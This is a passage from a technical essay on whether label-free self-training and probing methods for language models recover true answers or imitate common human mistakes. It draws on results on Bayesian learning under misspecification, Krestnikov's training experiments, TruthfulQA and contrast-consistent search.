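For example, suppose a model gives the human-imitating rule a weight of 80% and the truthful rule 20%, and it comes to a question on which they disagree. A verified label would raise the truthful rule's weight to 100%, while a label from a mistaken person would reduce it to zero. In both cases, the result depends on a label from outside the model.

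Suppose the model now draws the answer from its own probabilities and trains on it. It draws the human answer 80% of the time, which reduces the truthful rule's weight to zero. The other 20% of the time it draws the true answer, which raises the weight to 100%. The model becomes certain either way without learning anything, since the average weight is still 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100% = 20%. When any Bayesian learner updates on samples from its own predictions, its average belief afterwards is the belief it started with.

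Majority voting is worse for the truthful rule in this example. With many samples, the human answer wins almost every vote, so the truthful rule's weight falls from 20% to nearly zero. If the weights were reversed, voting would favour the truthful rule just as strongly.

Qiu and colleagues' bound on accuracy also needs outside labels, and they call the whole process semi-supervised because pretraining had already supplied outside data. They also cite a 2008 result by Ben-David and colleagues that, in the worst case, unlabelled data reduce the number of labels a learner needs by at most a constant factor. That factor can be large for complicated data and might reduce 111,000 labels to 1,000, but the learner would still need some labels.

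Unlike an ideal Bayesian learner, a real model can improve by working out the consequences of what it has already learned. The theorems don't cover this advantage of self-training. But more computation can also make a model better at predicting what people would say, so this advantage doesn't determine which policy the model will learn.

Self-training gets outside evidence when something other than the model checks its answers, such as a proof checker, a program test or a measurement. The model still writes the answers, but the verdicts don't depend on its prior. Each yes-or-no verdict provides at most one bit of information, and it helps distinguish truth from human imitation only if people might get the question wrong.

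## What goes wrong when no available hypothesis is exactly right?

The convergence theorems in the last section assume that the learner's list of hypotheses contains a correct description of whatever produces the labels, or descriptions arbitrarily close to it. Real lists often contain neither. A typical hypothesis is that people give the true answer with a 1% chance of error on every question, but people make more mistakes on long division than on the capital of France. When no hypothesis on the list describes the source exactly, the model is misspecified. The learner may then fail to find even the best hypothesis on its list, sometimes no matter how many labels it receives.

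### The closest hypothesis

KL divergence, the average number of extra bits per sample for using the wrong code, gives a precise meaning to "best". For a source p and a hypothesis q,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

where the sum covers all possible outcomes x. The divergence is zero only if q equals p.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example with two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80%. Suppose the real figure is 60%. The divergence is then 0.55 bits per toss for the 20% hypothesis and 0.15 for the 80% one. The 80% hypothesis is wrong, but it encodes each toss with 0.4 fewer bits on average, so after 100 tosses it should be about 40 bits ahead.

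In the coin example, learning settles on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, known as the KL projection of the source onto the model, and the usual hope is that it always does. It settles more slowly than it would with a correct hypothesis. After 50 tosses, the 20% hypothesis still fits at least as well as the better one in about 10% of runs, which would almost never happen if the coin really landed heads 80% of the time.

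Theorems support this hope if the list is simple enough that every hypothesis's average performance settles down at about the same time, as on a finite list. They also support it if the list is convex, meaning that any weighted average of hypotheses is also on the list. Long lists of separate rules for answering questions meet neither condition.

### A case where more data never helps

Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, constructed a source for which MDL keeps selecting a poor hypothesis. Their learner has a list of classifiers, which are rules for answering yes-or-no questions. It turns each classifier into a hypothesis about labels by adding an error rate that is the same for every question. This standard step looks harmless because the hypothesis closest to the source then uses the classifier with the fewest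 errors.

The list contains one good classifier, which is wrong on a random 20% of questions, and infinitely many bad ones. Suppose 70% of the questions are hard. Each bad classifier answers these by independent coin tosses and gets the other 30% right, so it is wrong on 35% of new questions.

Now suppose the learner has 100,000 labels. To encode them with a classifier that is wrong at a rate μ takes about H(μ) bits per label, where

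H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ)

The good classifier needs 0.722 bits per label, or about 72,200 bits in total. About 70,000 of the questions are hard, so a particular bad classifier matches all their labels with probability 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the list of bad classifiers is infinite, and one of roughly the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ will probably match them all by luck. That classifier fits the data perfectly, so the learner only has to specify its position on the list, which takes about 70,000 bits. MDL chooses this classifier because its description is about 2,200 bits shorter, even though it gets 35% of new questions wrong instead of 20%.

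More labels don't help, because both lengths grow in proportion to the data. With a million labels, a different bad classifier much further down the list leads by about 22,000 bits.

The construction works whenever the bad classifiers' error rate is below H(μ)/2. The gap is largest when the good classifier is wrong on 20% of questions. MDL can then select classifiers that are wrong on almost 36.1%, a gap of almost 16.1 percentage points. The same gap can occur with a Bayesian learner that picks the single most probable classifier.

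A full Bayesian learner averages over all the classifiers, so independent errors partly cancel. Grünwald and Langford therefore changed the construction so that 40% of the questions are hard, and even the good classifier's answers to them are random. The good classifier is always right on the easy questions, but the bad classifiers all get the same ones wrong, up to nearly 10% of them. Averaging can't remove these shared mistakes. The proven gap is smaller here, at most about 5.9 points, though Grünwald and Langford suspect the true gap can be as large as for MDL. They also proved that the Bayesian learner's long-run error rate can't exceed H(μ), the binary entropy of the best classifier's error rate, because each mistake adds at least one bit to the learner's total log loss. If the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the limit is about 29%.

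In Zhang's example from the last section, lucky hypotheses also beat the correct one, and counting each hypothesis's bits twice solved the problem. Doubling would work for the 20% example too, since the lucky classifier's bits would then count as 140,000. But if the good classifier is wrong on 5% of questions, a learner that counts the bits twice can still settle on classifiers that are wrong on up to about 7.2%. Whatever fixed multiple the learner uses, it will keep choosing badly for some source.

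A different kind of penalty does work. The Occam's Razor bound chooses the classifier with the lowest value of

(error rate on the labels) + √[(ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m]

where P is the classifier's prior probability and m is the number of labels. In the example with 100,000 labels, the lucky classifier scores about 0.49 and the good one about 0.21, so this rule picks the good one. Grünwald and Langford show that the rule approaches the lowest available error rate for every source. Qiu and colleagues' rule for labelled samples has a similar square-root penalty and would also choose correctly here. Their search without labels has no error rate to measure, so this protection doesn't carry over to it.

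Grünwald and Langford agree that nobody is likely to meet this exact problem in practice. But the same trouble can occur with a finite list of classifiers, and can last until the number of labels exceeds roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers. That is about 20 labels for a million classifiers, and 1,000 labels if there is one classifier for every setting of 1,000 on-off switches.

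### A simpler failure in linear regression

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in the published version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar failure in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. In their simulation, the outcome y depends on four of 50 input variables:

y = 0.1 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise

A fair coin toss decides whether each point is noisy or easy. The noisy points follow this formula, with a noise variance of 1/20. The easy points have inputs and an outcome of exactly zero, which fit the formula perfectly.

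The learner averages over models that use the first k variables, for k from 0 to 50. Every model assumes the noise has the same variance at every point. The best available hypothesis has the four correct coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two kinds of points.

Standard Bayesian learning took a long time to find this hypothesis. It gave most of its weight to models with far too many variables, and for the first 100 points or so its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data with 100 variables than with 50. This suggests that it would never recover with an unlimited number of variables, although Grünwald and van Ommen didn't prove that. When the noise really was equal everywhere, the same learner did very well, and extra variables made no difference.

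In a related test with curves instead of many variables, removing the easy points alone fixed the problem. Adding error-free data can therefore make a learner do worse. The effect was smaller, but still present, when the easy points were slightly noisy.

### How bad hypotheses can combine into good predictions

Grünwald and Langford give a simple example of the mechanism with three classifiers. On each question, one classifier, chosen at random, is right. A single coin toss decides whether the other two are both right or both wrong. Each classifier is therefore wrong on a third of the questions, and encoding the labels with any one of them takes 0.918 bits per label.

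An equal-weight mixture of the three classifiers takes 0.792 bits per label on average, which is better than any single classifier. Half the time, all three agree on the correct answer, which then takes no bits to encode. The other half of the time, only one is right, so the correct answer has a probability of 1/3 and takes 1.585 bits. But the mixture's most probable answer is the majority answer, which is wrong half the time, more often than any single classifier is.

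For the same reason, adding all the mixtures to the list isn't a reliable solution. It makes the list convex, so learning should converge, but possibly to a mixture that gives worse answers than one of the original classifiers.

In the regression, mixing lets the learner describe unequal noise with hypotheses that all assume equal noise. If a single hypothesis has the right coefficients but reduces the variance from 1/40 to 1/160, it saves one bit on every easy point, because its bell curve is twice as high at the centre. But it loses about 3.3 bits on every noisy point, because large deviations become much less probable, so a single hypothesis can't gain by lowering the variance.

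A mixture of many hypotheses with wrong coefficients can match noise that varies from point to point. At the easy points all the inputs are zero, so the coefficients have no effect and the hypotheses make nearly the same predictions. At the noisy points their predictions spread out, which gives the mixture a larger variance there. The learner saves more bits on the easy points than it loses on the noisy ones, even though most of the hypotheses in the mixture are far from the true line.

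Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because the mixture encodes the data in fewer bits than the best single hypothesis. In one run, the mixture had used over 43 fewer bits after about 90 data points. If the model and prior had been correct, the probability of a difference that large would have been less than one in 10 trillion.

Hypercompression also explains how the failure can coexist with a general guarantee for Bayesian prediction. The guarantee, which goes back to Barron, limits how many more bits the mixture needs than the best hypothesis, even under misspecification. It doesn't limit how bad the individual hypotheses are. Standard Bayesian learning is therefore safe to use for compressing data, but good compression isn't reliable evidence that it has found the right coefficients.

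### Learning more slowly

The proposed repair gives the data less influence. Ordinary Bayesian learning weights each hypothesis by its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. The generalized version raises the second factor to a power η, called the learning rate:

weight of H ∝ P(H) · P(D | H)^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian learning, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. In terms of description length, the learner minimises L(H) + η · L(D|H), so η = 1/2 has the same effect as counting the hypothesis's bits twice.

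For a small enough η, the resulting weights match those of an ordinary Bayesian learner with a different model that contains the source. A mixture of hypotheses can then no longer beat the best single one, so the usual convergence theorems apply. But learning is slower by a factor of roughly 1/η. In some problems no positive η is small enough. When one is, the right value depends on the unknown source, so the learner has to choose it from the data.

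The SafeBayes method tries a range of learning rates. For each one, it goes through the data in order, predicts every point from the earlier ones, and adds up the scores of those predictions. It then picks the learning rate with the lowest total. To score a prediction, it calculates the bits for each hypothesis separately and averages them. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one gives the next outcome a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. Their mixture gives it 0.5, which takes 1 bit, but SafeBayes averages 0.15 and 3.32 bits to get 1.74. A set of bad hypotheses therefore doesn't score well just because its mixture predicts well.

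In the main simulation, SafeBayes usually chose a learning rate η of about 0.4. It needed about twice as many data points as when the model was correct, which is as good as one could expect when half the points are identical. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than standard Bayesian learning. A more obvious method, choosing the η under which the mixture predicts best, failed because its score rewards hypercompression, which leads to values near 1. Cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of its training, also failed when Grünwald and van Ommen scored it in bits, but it worked when they scored it by squared error.

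Later research hasn't produced a universal method for choosing the rate. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Wu and Martin in which no method handled severe misspecification in every case. One newer method picks the rate by checking whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check can't distinguish between learning rates in the standard linear model with bell-shaped noise. Researchers were still proposing alternatives in late 2026, for example in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026).

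### Easy questions and hard questions

A set of questions can have the same structure as these examples. Suppose half of 10,000 yes-or-no questions are easy, and people always label them correctly. The other half are hard, and 40% of their labels are wrong because of random slips. Overall, 20% of the labels are wrong. Leaving out the program that all the hypotheses share, the description lengths are:

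| Hypothesis | Bits for 10,000 labels | Answers to new hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| True answers, with one error rate for all questions | 7,219 | True |
| True answers to easy questions, plus a stored copy of every hard label | 5,000 | Arbitrary |
| True answers, with separate error rates for easy and hard questions | 4,855 | True |

If the third hypothesis isn't available, the learner does better by memorising the noise than by answering truthfully. If half the questions are hard, this happens when more than about 22% of the hard labels are wrong.

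In the last section, random slips didn't lead a learner to false answers as long as most labels for each question were correct. This example is an exception, because the learner answers new hard questions incorrectly even though most people would answer them correctly. It therefore ends up with neither the truthful policy nor the human-imitating one. The easy questions contribute to the failure by lowering the overall error rate, which makes errors on hard questions look less probable than they are.

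This is only an analogy for self-training. Grünwald, Langford and van Ommen show that such failures can happen with particular sources and priors, but not that they are common. Their results also assume independent samples from a fixed source, whereas in self-training the model that produces the labels keeps changing. No such theorem is known for language-model self-training.

A language model can also avoid this mistake by giving each answer its own probability and being less confident about hard questions. But training on majority votes can bring the mistake back. If a model's answers split 99 to 1 on one question and 51 to 49 on another, both majority answers become labels that count equally. Keeping the vote shares would preserve the difference, but it wouldn't help where the model is confidently wrong.

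The example with three classifiers gives a reason to prefer coherence optimization to voting. Suppose a prior gives equal probability to three policies, each of which follows one classifier on every question. Voting on each question separately gives wrong answers half the time, while selecting one policy gives wrong answers only a third of the time, because it doesn't combine the classifiers' shared errors.

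It may seem that coherence optimization does the opposite of the repair, since it raises the inverse temperature β above 1 while SafeBayes lowers η below 1. But the two numbers multiply different things. Let A again be the new answers and B the data the model has already learned from, and treat A as the hypothesis. The two scores are then

with β: β · [log₂ P(A) + log₂ P(B | A)]

with η: log₂ P(A) + η · log₂ P(B | A)

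Changing β affects how strongly the best policy dominates but not how the policies rank, whereas changing η can change which policy is best. Lowering β therefore can't replace the repair, and raising it doesn't cause misspecification.

Raising β makes an existing error in the ranking more serious, as it did in the earlier example, where the human-imitating policy was 4 bits shorter than the truthful one. To apply η in this sense, developers would have to give the old data less weight when they train the prior, because the ranking is already fixed by the time coherence optimization begins.

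## Does a pretrained model's prior favour true answers or common human ones?

A search without labels can only find what the pretrained prior already ranks highly. Pretraining sets that ranking from text that contains both true answers and popular mistakes. Training a model on equal amounts of each is one way to find out what it learns from such text.

### Training on contradictory solutions

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

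In one version of the data, the errors were random. A wrong solution might simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of the correct 2x + 15. In another version, all wrong solutions to problems of the same type followed one false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which gives 2x + 5.

To see which solutions a model favoured, Krestnikov calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)]

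where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced for that problem, about 12 on average for random errors. Half of the solutions in the data are correct, so a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data scores exactly 50%.

| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
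| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors are random, correct solutions have a 9-point advantage beyond what their frequency explains in a model with 86 million parameters. A second set of problems, built differently, gave 59.4%. When the errors all follow one consistent false rule, correct solutions have no advantage at any model size.

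The figures below 50% don't show that small models favour false answers. The smallest models are bad at arithmetic and give probability to many strings that never occurred in their data. When Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on correct solutions only, correct solutions still scored just 64.1% on a similar measure, compared with 99.7% for an 86-million-parameter model. The false rule has a slight lead because its solutions are a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

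The pattern also appeared in ordinary text. Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs gave the original the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

### Why the compression explanation failed

Minimum description length seems to explain these results. One set of rules generates all the correct solutions, whereas a learner has to memorise random errors one by one. A consistent false rule is about as short as the true one, so neither has an advantage. If this is right, lengthening the false rule should increase the preference for truth.

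The first version of the paper reported that. Krestnikov trained models on data with several false rules, choosing one at random for each problem, so specifying which rule applies takes extra bits. With one false rule, the model gave the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one in 47% of pairs. This rose to 79% with two rules and 90% with ten.

But comparing two solutions is misleading when errors can take several forms. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to the correct solution and 25% to each of two wrong ones. The correct solution is twice as likely as either wrong one, even though the model has only copied the frequencies in its data. Splitting the same 50% among more wrong solutions would widen that gap without making the correct solution any more likely.

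The correct solution's share against all the wrong solutions together was 47.9% with one false rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The apparent preference for truth had arisen because the wrong solutions split the probability of error among them. Even in the main experiment at 86 million parameters, comparing the correct solution with only the single error in the data gives 77.6%, which overstates the preference threefold.

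Krestnikov then lengthened a single false rule, which added an offset to the first multiplication in a problem. The offset came from a stored table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. At 86 million parameters, as the table grew, the correct share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against only the error in the data, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against every error the table could produce. Models that hadn't learned the longer tables were spreading probability over many possible offsets. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the false system.

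The one-entry table is also an exception to the main result. Although it is a single consistent false rule, the correct solutions held more than half the probability at every size. Nobody has explained why this rule lost probability when the others didn't.

### Errors that a model can predict

What did move the correct share was whether the model could predict which error would appear. In a later experiment, Krestnikov always measured the correct solution against the same set of about 17 possible errors, and changed only how the training data selected one of them. The results for a model with 474 million parameters were:

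| What determines the error in the training data | Correct share |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| The sum of all the numbers in the problem, a pattern the model never learned | 54.8% |
| The last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| The last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% |

When the model can learn the pattern, the share correct falls from about 55% to about 43%. The contrast between chance and one digit persisted in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

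Popular misconceptions are predictable in this way. People who are wrong about what happens after you break a mirror tend to give the same wrong answer. But the experiment doesn't show that the model favours learnable errors over the truth. Compared only with the error that the one-digit pattern selected, the correct solution still held 65.1%. The low total may mean that the model had become less certain of the arithmetic, and the models in different rows also trained on different problems.

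Comparing the correct answer with each wrong answer separately, rather than with all of them together, is a poor test of whether pretraining favours truth, but a split among the errors can still help a self-training search find the truth. Suppose the model gives each correct answer 50% probability and spreads the rest evenly over 12 unrelated errors. A correct answer then takes 1 bit and any particular error takes 4.6. Over 100 problems, the correct policy takes 100 bits and an entirely wrong one about 458. Although the errors hold half the probability, the most coherent policy is correct because the errors disagree with one another.

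Krestnikov found a related effect when the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their most probable solution to each problem. Models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%.

Errors that all follow one false rule get no such penalty, so their frequency matters. When 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. Random errors did much less harm. With four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model still gave correct solutions a 36.1% share, compared with the 20% their frequency would predict.

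Consistency with other facts might help a model favour the truth over a mistake many people share. When Krestnikov added steps that checked a result using another kind of mathematics, the smallest model favoured the correct solution in 71% of pairs instead of 47%. At 86 million parameters, the share rose less, from 51% to 60.5%. This only weakly supports Qiu and colleagues' argument that false answers fit badly with related ones, because nobody measured the effect against all possible errors.

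### Questions that people get wrong

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of whether language models repeat human mistakes, and Wen and colleagues later used it to evaluate internal coherence maximization. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories such as health, law and superstition. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of them, while a person with internet access scored 94%.

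Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but unhelpful, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call the second answer an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is probable given the model's training text. A larger model fits that text better, so it may also reproduce the text's mistakes better.

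To check whether the questions were just confusing for large models, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each to make it ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these altered questions. In another version of the original test, they compared the probabilities that models gave to prepared true and false answers, which is close to comparing answer code lengths one question at a time. No model did significantly better than guessing.

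TruthfulQA can't be used to estimate how often a prior favours the popular mistake, because its questions were chosen to elicit false answers. 437 of them were left after candidates that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly were discarded. The scoring is also lenient, since "I don't know" counts as truthful. The best model's answers were both truthful and informative only 21% of the time.

The 2021 results no longer describe current models, and truthfulness didn't keep declining with size. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a follow-up in which it began to rise again beyond a certain size. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that language models were less likely than people to accept these myths. Web text contains both the myths and their refutations, so these models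 weren't just repeating majority opinion.

High scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA warrant some caution. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules could score 79.6% without using the questions. The benchmark's makers then released a corrected version, and *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that models scored about the same on both, so the flaw probably hadn't raised their scores much. But even the two-option format contains surface clues, and *Judging by the cover* cut the answer pairs from 790 to 476 to make those clues nearly useless.

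A model can also switch between favouring true answers and plausible ones during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contains obviously true or false statements, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then judges common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.

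The examples in the prompt fit two rules, "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true", just as the easy scenes in the SmartVault fit both reporters. As pretraining went on, models switched back and forth between the two rules instead of moving steadily towards truth. Which rule a model's prior favours can therefore depend on when its developers stop pretraining it.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

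Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model trained on both true and false claims learns to tell them apart by recognising groups of writers with a shared character, which they call a persona. No writer is right about everything, but those who are usually right may share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model that recognises a persona from a few sentences can predict how the writer will answer questions on other subjects.

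They tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. A linear probe used Alpaca's activations, taken after it read a TruthfulQA question but before it answered, to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, where 100% is perfect. This was better than guessing but far from reliable.

They then trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers reduced them to 10%. Practice at answering questions doesn't explain the improvement, since training on ordinary trivia lowered the score to 24%. It is harder to rule out that the model learned a shortcut, since "no" is often the right answer in this benchmark. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only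 from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

In a more controlled test, Joshi and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic written by invented authors. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. When each author was either reliable on every symbol or unreliable on all of them, the model learned to predict that an author who had been right about three symbols would be right about a fourth, which it had never seen that author use.

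In another version, each author was right about a different pair of symbols, so an author's reliability on one symbol was only weak evidence of reliability on the others. The model then tended to expect the most reliable new author to be wrong about the fourth symbol, because that author most resembled one who had been wrong about it. The model had seen each symbol used correctly by some author, but it had no group of truthful authors to copy.

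Probes could read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever kind of author it was imitating. So a model may contain both a truthful policy and a human-imitating one, with the persona determining which answer it gives. This fits the idea that each policy needs only a short pointer.

But a truthful persona is still a model of people. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept. If experts get a question wrong, a persona learned from them will probably get it wrong too, even if what the model has learned about the world implies the right answer. Joshi and colleagues also say that, if their hypothesis is right, models could not generalise to settings where the training data contain no truthful statements.

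### Which persona wins over many questions?

Joshi and colleagues made true and false answers equally easy to compute, but did not settle whether one kind is simpler to model in real text. A small calculation shows how much this matters.

Suppose a prior contains two personas. The truthful persona has a weight of 0.1 and gives the true answer to any yes-or-no question with probability 0.9. The ordinary-human persona has a weight of 0.9 and gives the popular answer with probability 0.8. On n questions where the popular answer is false, the probabilities of the two policies are

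P(all true) = 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ

P(all popular) = 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.1ⁿ

With one question, the popular answer has a probability of 73% and the true answer 27%. But each further true answer takes only 0.15 bits, while each further popular answer takes 0.32. This difference makes up for the true answers' initial disadvantage of about 3.2 bits after 18.7 questions, so the truthful policy is the most coherent one from 19 questions on. A policy that mixes true and popular answers is never the most coherent, because it fits neither persona well.

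Now swap the two probabilities, so that the truthful persona gives its preferred answer with probability 0.8 and the ordinary-human persona with 0.9.

| Questions | True answers, original | Popular answers, original | True answers, swapped | Popular answers, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 bits | 0.5 bits | 2.6 bits | 0.3 bits |
| 10 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| 19 | 6.21 | 6.27 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
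| 100 | 18.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 15.4 |

After the swap, the popular answers take fewer bits for any number of questions, and the gap grows as questions are added. The swap doesn't change which answers are true. Over many questions, the search selects the persona whose answers are more predictable, even if that persona is rare in the training text.

Questions on which everyone agrees also matter. If both personas give the same answer to 18 questions and differ on one, then with the original numbers the most coherent policy still gives the true answer to that one. The shared answers help to establish which persona is speaking, and with the swapped numbers that persona is the ordinary human.

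Nobody has measured these probabilities for real text. True answers might be more probable because accurate writers describe the same world and so should often agree, while many mistakes differ from person to person. But popular misconceptions circulate in nearly fixed wording, which might make them more probable than the truth, since careful writers qualify what they write or disagree about details. Which answer is more probable could therefore vary by subject.

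The search may not find the truthful policy even when that policy is the most coherent. At β = 1, even a very long search follows the truthful persona only 10% of the time, regardless of the number of questions. A larger β favours the truthful persona once there are enough questions, but a finite run can remain on the other persona.

Suppose a run with 100 questions starts from popular answers. To redraw each answer, the model infers the persona from the other 99, and about 59 of those would have to be true for the truthful persona to become the more likely one. While the model is imitating ordinary people at β = 1, only about 20 will be true at any time. A larger β makes it even less likely that enough true answers will turn up by chance.

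An experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows that a search can settle on one persona. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job, and ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The style of the 4 emotional answers gradually spread to all 16, and its accuracy played no part. The final account of photosynthesis included the phrase "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues say they chose the clearest of three cases, and that the other two showed the same tendency less consistently.

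### Base, chat and reasoning models as priors

Training after pretraining also changes the prior. Qiu and colleagues compared three kinds of Qwen3 models: base models trained only to predict text, chat models trained further on human preferences, and reasoning models trained further on tasks with checkable answers. Each model scored the coherence of answers that eight other language models had given to open-ended research questions. Qiu and colleagues then calculated how closely those scores followed the eight models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare two answers and vote for the better one.

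Small base, reasoning and chat models performed about equally as priors. As the priors got larger, the performance trend was best for base models, worse for reasoning models and worst for chat models. Qiu and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences weakens the link between coherence and accuracy, and that reasoning training restores it.

However, they measured accuracy by the LMArena ratings, which are Elo scores calculated from people's votes for the answer they prefer. If voters share a misconception, an answer that repeats it can win. A prior that favours what people approve of could therefore do as well on this measure as one that favours the truth.

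Chat models predicted votes worst, although we might expect them to do best because they are trained on human preferences. This counts against reading the ratings as pure approval. But the training also changes the probabilities a model assigns to different wordings, and coherence depends on an answer's wording as well as its claims.

Eight models is also a very small sample. If the correlation between coherence and rating were 0.7, its 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.94, so differences between priors could easily be due to chance. A study would need to identify the voters' mistakes in advance, then score true and popular answers to the same questions, to separate truth from approval.

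## Do label-free methods recover what the model knows or what people think?

To distinguish a truthful policy from one that imitates humans, an experiment needs questions on which the two give different answers. The researchers have to know both answers, and the model has to know the true one. Most tests of label-free methods use standard benchmarks, where a careful person and an accurate model would usually agree, so either policy could score high.

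### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an influential early method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a linear probe on a model's activations without using correct answers. Researchers turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both. They rescale the activations so that the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts have the same average, which removes most of the information about which word came last.

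The probe gives each text a probability of being true. If these are p(yes) and p(no), training minimises the sum over all questions of

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is large when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second is large when neither is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that gives 0.5 to both, favoring neither answer, makes the first term zero but still has a loss of 0.25. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a model's knowledge should follow the laws of probability, and that few other features of its activations would.

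Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't identify knowledge. If a probe gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 wherever people would say yes, and the reverse everywhere else, both terms of the loss are zero. The loss is also zero for the truthful policy and for one that picks each answer by coin toss. For a hundred questions, all 10³⁰ or so policies tie, because the loss has no term that compares the answers to different questions.

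A real probe can't reproduce every policy, since it uses only one direction in the activations. To see which policy it finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla-70B, a language model, whether film reviews were positive or negative. On ordinary prompts, CCS and two simpler label-free methods did well. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word.

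The next test replaced the random word with an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review. The researchers chose this opinion at random. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. A probe trained on correct labels still predicted the actual sentiment, so the activations contained the right answer.

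This test could distinguish truth from a stated opinion, because Alice was wrong half the time. But Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation. Each text gives both Alice's view and the proposed answer as "positive" or "negative", and the probe may only detect whether the two words match.

Another test avoids this problem because the prompt never states Alice's view of the text being classified. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice names each text's topic correctly unless it is about a company, in which case she always answers wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer and the rest gave the right one, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. The other label-free methods mostly gave the right answer. So the same loss on the same data can produce either a truthful probe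 or one that reproduces a person's answers, though the person here is an invented character whose errors the prompt explains.

The prompt's wording affected the results even when it didn't include a character's opinion. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the methods did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt but better when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid common myths. If the probes recovered the model's knowledge, this instruction shouldn't change the result.

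Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have similar trouble, even if they checked for more kinds of consistency. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be consistent.

### Internal coherence maximization on benchmarks

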